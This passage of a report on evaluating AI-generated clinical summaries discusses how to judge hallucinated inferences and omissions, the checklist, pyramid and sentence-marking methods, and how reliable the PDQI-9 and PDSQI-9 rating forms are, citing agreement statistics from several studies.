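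The raters followed that definition. They penalized the encephalopathy diagnosis, although the caller had mentioned both the cirrhosis and the altered mental state. They also penalized statements about hemodynamic stability (whether blood pressure and circulation were adequate) that GPT-4o had inferred from the vital signs or from a description of the patient as pale or sweating. The raters did not report these inferences as wrong. In seven summaries, GPT-4o also inferred times that nobody on the call had given, partly because the prompt asked for the number of minutes since the chest pain began.

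Some summaries also contained real fabrications. On several occasions, the referring doctor said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary listed it as given. A doctor who relies on that summary may withhold a drug that the patient still needs. Both these errors and the plausible diagnosis lowered the score for freedom from hallucination, so its average doesn't show how dangerous the summaries were. That average was 4.4, tied with thoroughness for the lowest of the eight.

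Agreement between the paired raters was poor. Across all eight qualities they gave identical scores 62% of the time, and the average weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.19. Three-quarters of all scores were 5s, which tends to lower kappa. One rater's strictness also contributed. Five summaries had much worse agreement than the rest, and this rater had scored all five, giving the lower average in four. The rater's comments were mostly about missing information, timing and inferences. Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring fabrication and valid inference separately in future.

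#### The case for permissiveness

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by the research group of Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, would go further and count reasonable clinical inferences as supported, on the grounds that a clinical note is an interpretation. In the paper's main example, a patient who takes ibuprofen daily describes burning stomach pain after meals. The doctor orders a test for ulcer-causing bacteria and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining, but never says "peptic ulcer disease". A note without that working diagnosis would be poor, and training a model to avoid such statements may produce notes that are faithful but leave out the reasoning.

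The group had a language model judge AI notes from 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge had to flag anything not directly stated in the conversation. It fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%, when the judge could accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences.

That is a large effect, but inference accounts for only part of it. The first set of instructions was so literal that the judge flagged "postprandial pain" when the patient had said the pain came after eating. Dua and colleagues' strict rule rejects clinical plausibility and speculative inference as support, but it accepts an unambiguous paraphrase. The second judge could also consult a medical knowledge base, which the first could not. Two average rates can be close even if the judge and the humans flagged different claims.

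The examples also show that a permissive rule can accept details that were never in the consultation. The second judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", a recommendation that the doctor never made, because guidelines support it. The advice may be sound, but a later reader would take it for this doctor's plan. The same note lists "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking, though the patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. Pack-years are packs per day multiplied by years, so the model had assumed a pack a day. A lenient rater could easily read this as a translation into medical language and miss the invented quantity.

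#### The case for strictness

The main argument for a strict rule is that the next reader can't see which statements the model inferred. Once "hepatic encephalopathy" is in a summary, it looks like a diagnosis somebody made, and other doctors may copy it into later notes. The inference may also be wrong, since confusion in a patient with a heart attack could come from poor blood flow to the brain. If the summary reports the confusion and the cirrhosis instead, the receiving doctor can decide what the cause is. A strict rule is also easier to apply consistently, because raters only have to check whether the claim is in the source, not whether a sensible colleague would infer it. Permissive raters are most likely to be fooled by fabrications that sound medically plausible, which a busy doctor is also least likely to catch.

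Strict judging also has a drawback, because it can produce an alarming error rate made up largely of harmless statements. Physicians would do badly by the same rule, as their discharge summaries did when Dua and colleagues checked them.

The better rule depends on who will read the text. A doctor reviewing a scribe's draft of their own consultation knows whether they had an ulcer in mind and can delete the diagnosis if they didn't, so a permissive rule does limited harm. A doctor receiving a transferred patient was not on the call and can't check the diagnosis this way. The strict rule seems the safer default for transfer summaries and for most summaries of long records.

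### Labelling inferences separately

If raters give inferences a separate label, anyone can later compute the error rate under either rule, so evaluators don't have to settle the dispute before rating begins.

*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, published by the AI scribe company Abridge in August 2025, sets out such a scheme, with five levels of support. An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently draw it from the transcript alone. It is questionable if other interpretations are also plausible. The table applies the five levels to cases from this and earlier sections.

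| Label | Example | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | "Postprandial pain", when the patient said it hurts after eating | Correct | Correct |
| Reasonable inference | "Peptic ulcer disease" as a working diagnosis, from the symptoms, the ibuprofen and the tests ordered | Error | Correct |
| Questionable inference | Vitamin D "unchanged", when the discharge list leaves it out | Error | Error |
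| Unmentioned | A family history of colon cancer that nobody brought up | Error | Error |
| Contradiction | "Intubated due to septic shock", when the notes say it was for a procedure | Error | Error |

The scheme narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. The Belgian clinicians who disagreed about vitamin D might all have accepted that "unchanged" was an inference and disagreed only about whether it was reasonable. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians will differ on that point. Its example of a reasonable inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. Even this is debatable, because doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes. Abridge's document does not report how often its annotators agreed on the five levels, so an evaluator who adopts them should test them on a small sample first. If raters can't reliably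 separate reasonable from questionable inferences, a single label for all inferences would still distinguish inferences from inventions.

Raters should cite the passages from which an inference follows, as they would for a supported claim. A rater who can't point to any should choose "unmentioned", however likely the statement seems. If a claim is partly right, such as one that names the correct drug but the wrong dose, splitting it again is better than arguing about which label fits the whole.

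Abridge also has raters grade the likely harm of each claim that lacks direct support as major, moderate or minimal. Grading harm separately from support would have helped with the transfer calls. Under a strict rule, the inferred diagnosis and the drug that nobody gave would both have counted against the summary, but readers could have seen from the harm grades which one was likely to hurt a patient.

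## Judging omissions

To find omissions, a rater has to start from the source, because checking a summary claim by claim covers only what the summary includes.

Most of what a summary leaves out is not important enough to include. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians go through the notes from 16 hospital stays sentence by sentence. The first clinician found that the AI summaries did not cover 1,300 of the 1,808 sentences, but considered only 264 of those important enough to count as omissions.

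How important a detail is depends on the case and on who will read the summary. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for scoring omissions, gives the example of a patient who loves iceberg lettuce. A doctor would normally leave that out, but it could be critical if the doctor suspects a *Listeria* infection, which can come from contaminated food.

An evaluator can let raters spot omissions freely, give them a list of essential facts, or have them judge every sentence of the source.

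### Letting raters spot what is missing

The simplest method is for a rater to read the source and the summary and write down whatever the summary should have included. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) reports a careful version of this. Five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each and wrote their own notes. For each consultation, they then corrected five other notes and copied out every incorrect statement and every omission. Four of these notes came from long-outdated language models. The doctor who ran the consultation wrote the fifth, though the evaluators didn't know that.

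Each evaluator spent about 30 hours on the work, or roughly six minutes per note. Their agreement was 0.541 for the number of incorrect statements but only 0.374 for omissions, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle several raters and numerical counts. Poor preparation is an unlikely cause, since the evaluators had all trained on a practice note and met the researchers every week. Moramarco and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to style, because some doctors write thorough notes while others record only the most important facts.

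The evaluators also found an average of 3.9 omissions in the doctors' notes, compared with 6.6 in the AI notes. Many of the doctors' omissions probably reflect differences in style rather than things they forgot. An AI's omission count is hard to interpret unless the same raters also count omissions in human notes, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI wrote each note.

Raters who search freely also overlook omissions. Bedi and colleagues asked three clinicians to highlight important source content that was missing from AI summaries. Working without help, they highlighted on average 50.4% of the omissions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had labelled beforehand. They may have disagreed with GPT-5 about some of the rest, but probably not about all of them.

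High percent agreement can hide these problems. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had pairs of resident physicians review GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. An omission was anything in the doctor's note that the reviewer "deemed relevant" and the summary lacked. The pairs agreed 91.9% of the time before discussing their differences, and they eventually found omissions in 47% of the summaries. But they checked up to ten parts of each summary, and the part with the most omissions, the physical examination, had them in only 20% of summaries. If the 91.9% counts each part separately, much of it is agreement that nothing was missing.

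### Agreeing on a list first

Raters can't disagree about which facts to look for if they all have the same list. Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, set out a way to make one:

1. A clinician listens to the recording of a consultation and lists every fact in it, including irrelevant ones, with long items split into shorter ones.
2. The clinician marks each fact as critical (leaving it out could lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment), non-critical (a complete note should have it, but its absence won't affect care) or irrelevant.
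3. The clinician listens again to catch anything missing from the list.
4. Other clinicians, who need not hear the recording, mark each fact as present in the AI's note or absent from it.

While making the list, the clinician also reads two AI notes to check the list's level of detail. These notes should ideally come from outside the evaluation, so that they can't influence what the clinician thinks to list.

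A list for a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took about an hour to make. Checking a note against the list and for incorrect statements took about 15 minutes. Because the same list can be used for any number of notes on the same consultation, the method suits comparisons between models better than one-off checks.

Three clinicians who used these lists for 20 real consultations reached an alpha of 0.739 on whether each fact was present and 0.969 on the number of absent facts. Moramarco and colleagues reported 0.374 for the number of absent facts with free spotting, but Savkov and colleagues caution that the two studies are not directly comparable. Raters also agree more easily on counts when the lists differ in length, because every rater tends to find more absent facts on a long list.

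Using a list moves much of the disagreement to an earlier step, deciding what goes on the list. When two clinicians made lists for the same ten mock consultations, 93.7% of the first clinician's items were on the second's list, but only 78.3% of the second's were on the first's. They also disagreed about importance. In a consultation about a swollen elbow, one clinician marked as critical that the patient first noticed the problem in the shower, and the other marked it irrelevant. If only one clinician makes the list, nobody will see this disagreement, because every rater applies that clinician's opinion.

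### How the list changes the count

Suppose a hospital doctor and a general practitioner each list ten essential facts from the same record, and six facts are on both lists. The two doctors then check one summary and agree completely about what it contains.

| Facts | Number | In the summary | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Only on the hospital doctor's list | 4 | 4 | 0 |
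| Only on the general practitioner's list | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The summary omits one of the ten facts on the hospital doctor's list and four of the ten on the general practitioner's. If the evaluator counts only the facts on both lists, the summary omits one of six (17%). If the evaluator merges the lists, the summary omits four of fourteen (29%). Each rate is correct for its own list, so the evaluator should choose the rule for combining lists before anyone sees the summary.

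Raters can also report the same number of omissions without agreeing on which facts are missing. If the summary had left out one fact the doctors shared and two of the four unique to each doctor, both would have reported three omissions, but only one would have been the same. Evaluators should therefore compare raters' judgments fact by fact.

### Weighting facts by how many people chose them

The evaluator could also keep all fourteen facts and give more weight to those on both lists. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), developed this idea for news summaries as the pyramid method. Several people summarize the same articles, and annotators break the summaries into content units, each no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all mentioned that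 two Libyans had been accused, so that unit had a weight of 4. The year of the indictment appeared in three and had a weight of 3. The units form a pyramid because few appear in every summary and many appear in only one.

Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, describe a version of the score that suits omissions:

score = *D* / *Max*,

where *D* is the total weight of the units in the summary under test. *Max* is the highest total possible for a summary with as many units as the human ones have on average.

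In the example, the six shared facts each have a weight of 2 and the other eight each have a weight of 1. The best possible ten-fact summary would score 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16. The actual summary has five shared facts and five others, for a total of 15, so its score is 15/16, or 0.94. The general practitioner still lacks four facts, but the summary gets credit for including the hospital doctor's facts instead. That credit is reasonable if both doctors will read the summary, but not if only the general practitioner will.

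Two people are too few to produce stable weights. Nenkova and Passonneau found that scores based on a single human summary could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who wrote it. They recommended using at least five human summaries for 100-word news summaries. Few hospitals could pay five physicians to summarize every stay in the sample.

A larger problem for medicine is that the number of writers who include a fact is an imperfect guide to its importance. Nenkova and colleagues assume that the writers are equally capable. But if only one of five physicians notices an allergy deep in the record, the allergy gets the lowest weight, even though it may be the most important fact.

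Later researchers mostly tried to reduce the work the method requires. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a 2019 revision that stopped merging and weighting the units, so a fact that four people mention can appear four times. It also covers attempts to automate the method. Researchers still haven't settled on how to define a unit. A recent definition calls for splitting facts until further splitting would no longer reduce ambiguity. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticizes this definition as ambiguous.

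### Marking every sentence of the source

Raters can also skip the list and judge the source one sentence at a time. *Artemis* (2020) describes a way to do this for general documents that takes less work than the pyramid. Several judges select source sentences for summaries of different lengths, and their choices determine each sentence's weight.

Bedi and colleagues used a simpler form of this in *CARE* (June 2026). Two clinicians independently judged whether each source sentence was important and whether the summary covered it. An important sentence that was not covered counted as an omission. The same clinicians also checked the summary sentences for hallucinations.

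Judging every source sentence is slow for long records. The 16 hospital stays averaged 113 source sentences, so each clinician made about 226 judgements per stay to find the omissions. The method also lets raters mark too much as important. The first clinician marked 591 sentences as important, or 37 per stay, while the summaries averaged 14 sentences. A summary sentence can combine several facts, but some of the 264 omissions may reflect how short the summaries were. A length limit, which the judges for *Artemis* effectively had, would force raters to choose what matters most.

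The table compares the clinicians' agreement on both kinds of error. F1 is twice the number of sentences that both clinicians flagged, divided by the sum of the two clinicians' totals. It is 1 if they flagged exactly the same sentences and 0 if they had none in common.

| Source and error | Sentences judged | Flagged by first clinician | Flagged by second | Flagged by both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
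| Hospital stays, omissions | 1,808 | 264 | 259 | 222 | 0.85 |
| Hospital stays, hallucinations | 228 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Doctor–patient conversations, omissions | 826 | 27 | 31 | 21 | 0.72 |
| Doctor–patient conversations, hallucinations | 465 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-ray reports, omissions | 120 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Chest X-ray reports, hallucinations | 79 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |

Clinicians seem to agree far more about omissions than about hallucinations for the hospital stays, which would be surprising given the results for free spotting. For the conversations, where they flagged similar numbers of each error, they agree more about hallucinations. The X-ray reports have too few errors for a useful comparison.

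Differences in how common the errors are could explain both results. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of real errors and wrongly flag 2% of the other sentences, independently of each other. If 15% of sentences contain an error, roughly the share of omissions in the hospital stays, their expected F1 is about 0.80. If only 4% do, roughly the share of hallucinations there, it falls to 0.59, although the raters are just as accurate. For the conversations, the same calculation gives about 0.57 for omissions (3.5% of sentences) and 0.69 for hallucinations (6.5%). The calculated order matches the observed order both times, without assuming that either error is harder to judge. The actual 0.44 is lower than calculated, but with only four shared sentences that could easily be chance.

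The protocol also helps raters agree on omissions because it shows them every candidate, so they don't have to think of what is missing. Neighbouring sentences often concern the same problem, so two clinicians who both consider it important may agree several times about a single omission. Copied text can have the same effect. In another set of hospital records, about 19% of the sentences that the *CARE* tool marked as likely omissions repeated content it had already marked.

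These figures are therefore weak evidence that omissions are easier to agree on than hallucinations. They do suggest that clinicians can agree fairly well about omissions when they answer narrow questions about fixed sentences.

#### Using a model's labels instead

Because clinicians' time is expensive, Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label most of their data, with a human-written summary as a guide to importance. On omissions, its average F1 with the two clinicians was 0.80 for the hospital stays and 0.66 for the conversations, a little below the clinicians' agreement with each other. On hallucinations, it agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other for the hospital stays (0.48), but much less well for the conversations (0.56, against 0.80 between the clinicians), where it flagged only about half the sentences that they did.

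Even when raters agree well on average, a tool's error rate can differ greatly depending on whose labels are used. Bedi and colleagues tuned their tool on GPT-5's labels to mark the source sentences that a summary had probably omitted, then tested it on the clinicians' labels. For the conversations, it missed an average of 6.7% per document of the omissions marked by the first clinician, and 21.0% of those marked by the second. Their target was at most 15%, which the tool would meet only on the first clinician's labels. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test included only 15 conversations.

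The tool was also unselective on long records. To catch about 90% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled in hospital stays, it had to mark 62% of the source sentences. It may still be useful as a second check. In the trial with three clinicians, the share of labelled omissions that either the clinician or the tool marked rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time.

### A high faithfulness score with half the concepts missing

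An evaluator who checks only what a summary includes can miss very large omissions. In *CliniCIRCA* (September 2026), Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn the discharge summaries of 52 patients with psychiatric diagnoses into timelines and then into shorter summaries. They used a newer Gemini model to check whether each claim in a summary preserved the meaning of the timeline, which clinicians had helped to correct. All 52 summaries scored in the highest of five faithfulness bands, with only five distorted claims among them.

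The researchers also used software to match medical concepts, such as diseases and drugs, between the source and the summaries. Only 51.9% of the source's concepts appeared in the summaries. The two results are compatible because the faithfulness score did not penalize omissions, so it covered only half of faithfulness as this report defines it.

Calling the other 48.1% errors would be wrong. Two clinicians helped decide what the summaries should contain, and the instructions told the model to leave out laboratory results, vital signs, examination findings, allergies and most of the patient's past history. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would omit many concepts, so the concept count does not separate good omissions from bad ones either.

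The instructions may have excluded too much. They left out descriptions of a patient's affect, or outward emotional state, as routine examination findings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could remove changes in mood, which are central to psychiatric care. The same two clinicians wrote the specification and evaluated the summaries, so the study may understate how much other clinicians would disagree about what to keep. An independent psychiatrist with a list of essential facts might have found serious omissions in summaries that had received perfect scores.

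### Weighting omissions by possible harm

Omissions are often more common than fabrications, but they are often harmless. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which physicians gave feedback on 100 AI summaries of hospital stays. They reported omissions in 25% of the summaries and hallucinations in 2%, but rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. Some of the reported omissions were details that the summary mentioned without enough emphasis, which a rater with a checklist would have marked as present.

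Williams and colleagues had a senior emergency physician score every error in GPT-4's summaries from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Such low averages can hide serious errors. Two omissions scored 4, for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. Only one physician scored the errors, so the study does not show how closely a second would have agreed.

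*MED-OMIT* combines such judgements into one number. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation between doctor and patient, finds those missing from the summary and rates how much each would affect the list of possible diagnoses. A critical omission adds 1 point to the penalty, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. In one example, a summary for a tired, dizzy patient with heart failure omits five facts. Her low hemoglobin adds 1 point and her slightly reduced heart function 0.5. Her trip to Vermont, her two cheeseburgers and the fact that she isn't short of breath add 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8.

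The last of those weights is debatable. Breathlessness when lying flat is a classic sign of worsening heart failure, so many doctors would want to know that she did not have it.

A second rule partly corrects the pyramid's bias towards popular facts by raising the penalty for omitting rare but revealing ones. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or contradict each diagnosis for the same underlying reason, and a fact in a group of *n* gets a score of 1/*n*. The penalty for omitting a fact is the larger of its importance and its highest group score. If three symptoms all point to inflammation, the penalty for omitting one can be as low as 1/3, because the other two still suggest it. If eating lettuce is the only evidence for *Listeria*, the penalty for omitting it is a full point, even though the diagnosis is unlikely. A summary's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for its omissions.

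Three doctors checked GPT-4's work and agreed with 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance ratings. The second figure is probably too high because the doctors saw GPT-4's rating first and only had to change it if they disagreed.

Weighting omissions made little difference when Schumacher and colleagues compared eight models. The average penalty per omission was between about 0.63 and 0.66 for every model, so ranking them by weighted score gives the same order as counting omissions. The weights are more useful for individual summaries, where one critical omission can matter more than five minor ones.

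Weights can also reduce disagreement between raters, if the raters agree on what is critical. Suppose the missing fact that both doctors listed in the earlier example is a penicillin allergy, and the general practitioner's other three missing facts are minor. The hospital doctor's score is 1.0 and the general practitioner's is 1.3, much closer than counts of one and four. But if the shared fact is minor and one of the general practitioner's own facts is critical, the scores are 0.1 and 1.3, and weighting has widened the relative gap. Clinicians in the *Consultation Checklists* study had an alpha of only 0.522 when they rated the importance of items in AI notes, so evaluators should expect both cases.

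Adding up the weights also makes ten trivial omissions, at 0.1 points each, count as much as one missing allergy, which few doctors would accept. A safer method is to have at least two clinicians independently decide which facts are critical, then to report the number of those facts omitted separately and use a weighted total only for the rest.

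## Choosing a rating form

Checking a typical AI summary claim by claim, for fabrications alone, would take one rater more than an hour at the speed of the VeriFact clinicians. A documentation quality instrument is much quicker, because the rater reads the source and the summary, then scores a handful of qualities. Many published ratings of AI-drafted notes come from such forms, so it matters how well their scores reflect fabrications and omissions.

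### The nine items of the PDQI-9

The first Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, published in 2008, had 22 items. Stetson, Bakken and colleagues cut it to nine in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (2012).

| Item | The ideal note |
|---|---|
| Up to date | Has the latest test results and recommendations |
| Accurate | Is true, with no incorrect information |
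| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters to the patient |
| Useful | Is highly relevant and offers valuable information or analysis |
| Organized | Has a structure that makes the patient's clinical course clear |
| Comprehensible | Is clear and unambiguous |
| Succinct | Is brief and doesn't repeat itself |
| Synthesized | Shows that the author understands the patient's condition and can plan care |
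| Internally consistent | Has no parts that contradict or ignore one another |

The form describes the ideal note but labels only the two ends of its five-point scale. It has no place to record individual errors. A rater who finds one invented drug in an otherwise correct note might give it a 4 for accuracy because nearly everything is right, or a 1 because the drug is dangerous. Researchers often add the nine scores, for a total between 9 and 45. A note with a 1 for accuracy and a 5 for everything else would still get 41.

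### Two tests with opposite results

The 2012 validation of the PDQI-9 was encouraging. Five years later, researchers at Cabrini, a private hospital in Melbourne, used the form to compare emergency department notes that physicians had written with and without human scribes. The two raters often gave the same note such different scores that the researchers began to investigate the form itself.

| | 2012 validation | 2017 Melbourne study |
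|---|---|---|
| Notes | 9 (three admission notes, three progress notes, three discharge summaries) | 217 emergency notes |
| Raters | 7 directors or assistant directors of training programs, and 24 attending physicians or chief residents | 9 emergency physicians, residents and nurses, two per note |
| Agreement between raters | ICC of 0.83 | Correlation of 0.07 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.93 |
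| Good notes against poor ones | Scores differed clearly | No significant difference |

One Melbourne note received 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. The researchers also had all nine raters score four notes chosen to represent good and poor quality. The totals for each note varied widely and did not separate the good notes from the poor ones. In the 2012 study, the totals did separate the best note from the worst, but the physicians had picked those two by their own general impression. That result shows only that the nine items reflect a general impression, which may be wrong.

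The choice of notes may explain part of the gap. The Melbourne notes came from 13 experienced emergency physicians and averaged 37.8 points out of 45. When notes are that similar, small differences of opinion between raters can outweigh the differences between notes. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the raters also failed to agree on the four notes that the researchers had picked to differ.

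The two agreement figures may also measure different things. The correlation of 0.07 compares one rater with another, while an ICC can describe the average of a whole group, which is more stable. The abstract of the 2012 study doesn't specify which kind of ICC its 0.83 is. If it describes the average of the seven directors, the figure for a single director would be about 0.41. If it describes the average of the 24 other physicians, the figure for a single physician would be about 0.17, not far from the Melbourne result.

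The raters also worked under different conditions. Raters using the PDQI-9 are supposed to review the patient's chart before scoring the note. During the form's development, internists had access to full medical histories and spent 7 to 10 minutes on each chart. The Melbourne raters saw a single consultation and took 2 to 4 minutes. One of them gave every note a 4 for accuracy because, the rater explained, it was impossible to judge without having been at the consultation. That rater was right, and more recent work has the same problem. In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* (2026), language models scored notes for accuracy and seven other qualities without a source to check them against. The paper acknowledges that the scores reflect plausibility and good language, not verification.

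Finally, the Melbourne raters had no training and did not agree on standards beforehand, and some were much stricter than others. Training might have helped, as the researchers suggest. The two studies differ in so many ways that no one can tell how much each difference contributed, but an evaluator can easily avoid two of the likely causes by giving raters the source record and some practice.

### Why consistent items do not mean that raters agree

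The Melbourne study had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, which many researchers would call excellent, although its raters hardly agreed at all. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, or how closely the items on a form rise and fall together. For a form with *k* items,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*s*ᵢ² / *s*ₜ²),

where *s*ᵢ² is the variance of the scores on item *i* and *s*ₜ² is the variance of the total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they move together, the total varies much more than that, and alpha approaches 1.

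Suppose one physician likes long notes and another likes short ones. Each gives a note the same score on all nine items, based on how much they like it overall.

| Note | First physician's score on every item | Second physician's score on every item |
|---|---|---|
| A (longest) | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D (shortest) | 2 | 5 |

Each total is nine times the score on any one item, so the variance of the totals is 81 times the variance of one item. Alpha is then 9/8 × (1 − 9/81) = 1, the highest possible value. Yet the physicians rank the notes in opposite order, and the correlation between their totals is −1.

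Something similar probably happened in Melbourne. If the consistency across items had come from the notes, two people who read the same note should have tended to agree about it. They didn't, so the consistency more likely came from the raters. Someone who likes a note overall may score every item generously, which psychologists call a halo effect, and a strict rater may mark down every item on every note. In either case, the nine scores provide much less evidence than nine independent scores would. A high alpha in a study of an AI product therefore doesn't show that the raters agreed.

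### A form made for AI summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* describes a more careful attempt. Nine people, among them physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised the PDQI-9 in three rounds of discussion and testing. Some worked for Epic Systems, a large vendor of medical record software. The group dropped "up to date" and "internally consistent", which they thought other items covered, and kept the other seven items. They added "cited", for whether the summary correctly links its statements to the source notes, and "stigmatizing", a yes-or-no item on language that could prejudice readers against the patient.

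The more important change is that each score has an anchor, a written description of what earns it. The anchors for the two items closest to fabrication and omission are, in shortened form:

| Score | Accurate | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every assertion is traceable to the notes | No omissions |
| 4 | An assertion doesn't match its source or timing, but the diagnosis and treatment are still right | Only potentially pertinent omissions |
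| 3 | An assertion from the notes is in the wrong context or wrongly specific | One pertinent omission |
| 2 | One major error, with an overt falsification or fabrication | One pertinent omission and several potentially pertinent ones |
| 1 | Several major errors | More than one pertinent omission |

An omission is pertinent if the missing fact would prompt someone to act. For example, leaving out a specialist's advice that the family doctor order a bone density scan is a pertinent omission. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only potentially pertinent. Under the instructions, raters should also not count a provider's mistake, such as a wrong dose in the record, as a fabrication when the summary repeats it. The one-line definition of "accurate" leaves this case open.

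These anchors bring the scores closer to a count, but only when there are few errors. A summary with two major fabrications and one with ten both score 1 for accuracy. The thoroughness scale also has a gap, because a summary with one pertinent and one potentially pertinent omission fits neither the 3 nor the 2.

#### How well the raters agreed

For the validation, GPT-4o wrote 100 summaries of real patients' notes, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B, wrote 50 each. Each summary covered three to five notes. Five junior and two senior physicians completed 779 evaluations. They first attended a live training session based on three example cases, then practised and scored three more. Junior physicians took a median of about 11 minutes per evaluation, including reading the notes.

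| Item | ICC(3,k), average of five raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.421 |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| Overall | 0.867 | 0.575 |

ICC(3,k) measures the reliability of the five raters' average score and ignores constant differences in strictness. For a hospital that plans to have one physician score each summary, the second column is more relevant, where accuracy and thoroughness reach only about 0.4. The raters agreed best on citations, which they could check by looking. They all gave the same yes-or-no answer about stigmatizing language for 87% of the summaries, but were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries on whether the notes contained anything for the model to synthesize.

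The overall Cronbach's alpha was 0.879. The study also reports an alpha for each item, but a single item's alpha has to be calculated across raters instead of items. That makes it the same quantity as ICC(3,k), so the two are not independent evidence of reliability. Their values match for all eight scaled items except "synthesized", which had an alpha of 0.666.

Some evidence suggests that these raters were less prone to a halo effect than the Melbourne raters. In a factor analysis, which groups items whose scores move together, "cited", "useful", "organized" and "succinct" formed one group, while "accurate" fell almost entirely outside it. The trained physicians seem to have judged accuracy separately from their general impression.

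#### The test on deliberately worse summaries

To test whether raters using the form could distinguish good summaries from bad ones, the researchers also had Mixtral and Llama write bad ones. The prompts for these models contained only "anti-rules", which were instructions to make mistakes such as fabrications and omissions. Raters scored these summaries significantly lower than the ones GPT-4o wrote from error-free prompts (p < 0.001).

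The PDSQI-9 thus passed a test similar to the one the PDQI-9 failed in Melbourne, but the PDSQI-9's test was easy. The bad summaries came from weaker models instructed to make errors, so the result doesn't show that the form can distinguish between two good commercial products. The deliberate errors probably also raised the agreement figures, because raters agree more easily when quality varies a lot. Agreement may well be lower on the output of a single modern model.

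### High scores for notes with fabrications

Researchers have continued to adapt both forms. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (2026) uses a modified PDQI-9, and *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* (2026) uses a modified PDSQI-9. Others have used language models to do the scoring, as in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025).

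In several of these studies, AI notes do well overall but worse on accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compares 18 pairs of outpatient notes. The AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, mainly because the AI notes were more thorough and better organized. The AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83. With 18 pairs, that difference could easily be chance, but even if it were real, readers couldn't see it from the total score.

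In one study in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* (2025), notes by ChatGPT averaged 35.9 on the PDQI-9, close to the study's benchmark of 36.6 for a good note, yet 4 of the 11 notes contained fictitious elements. Dictated notes averaged 31.6 and typed notes 30.4. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), which the review also covers, the notes averaged 29.7, between the benchmarks for good and bad notes, and had an average of 23.6 errors per case, mostly omissions. A single member of the study team assigned those PDQI scores. These models are old, but the form's weakness doesn't depend on the model.

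Asking raters separately about hallucinations can reveal a difference that average quality scores don't show. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) added a yes-or-no question about hallucinations to a modified PDQI-9. Palm and some of the other researchers worked for Suki, which makes the AI scribe they tested. Specialists scored one AI note and one physician's note for each of 97 recorded visits, without knowing which was which. The average scores were almost equal, at 4.20 out of 5 for the AI notes and 4.25 for the physicians' notes, but the specialists reported hallucinations in 31% of their reviews of AI notes and 20% of their reviews of physicians' notes. They still preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%.

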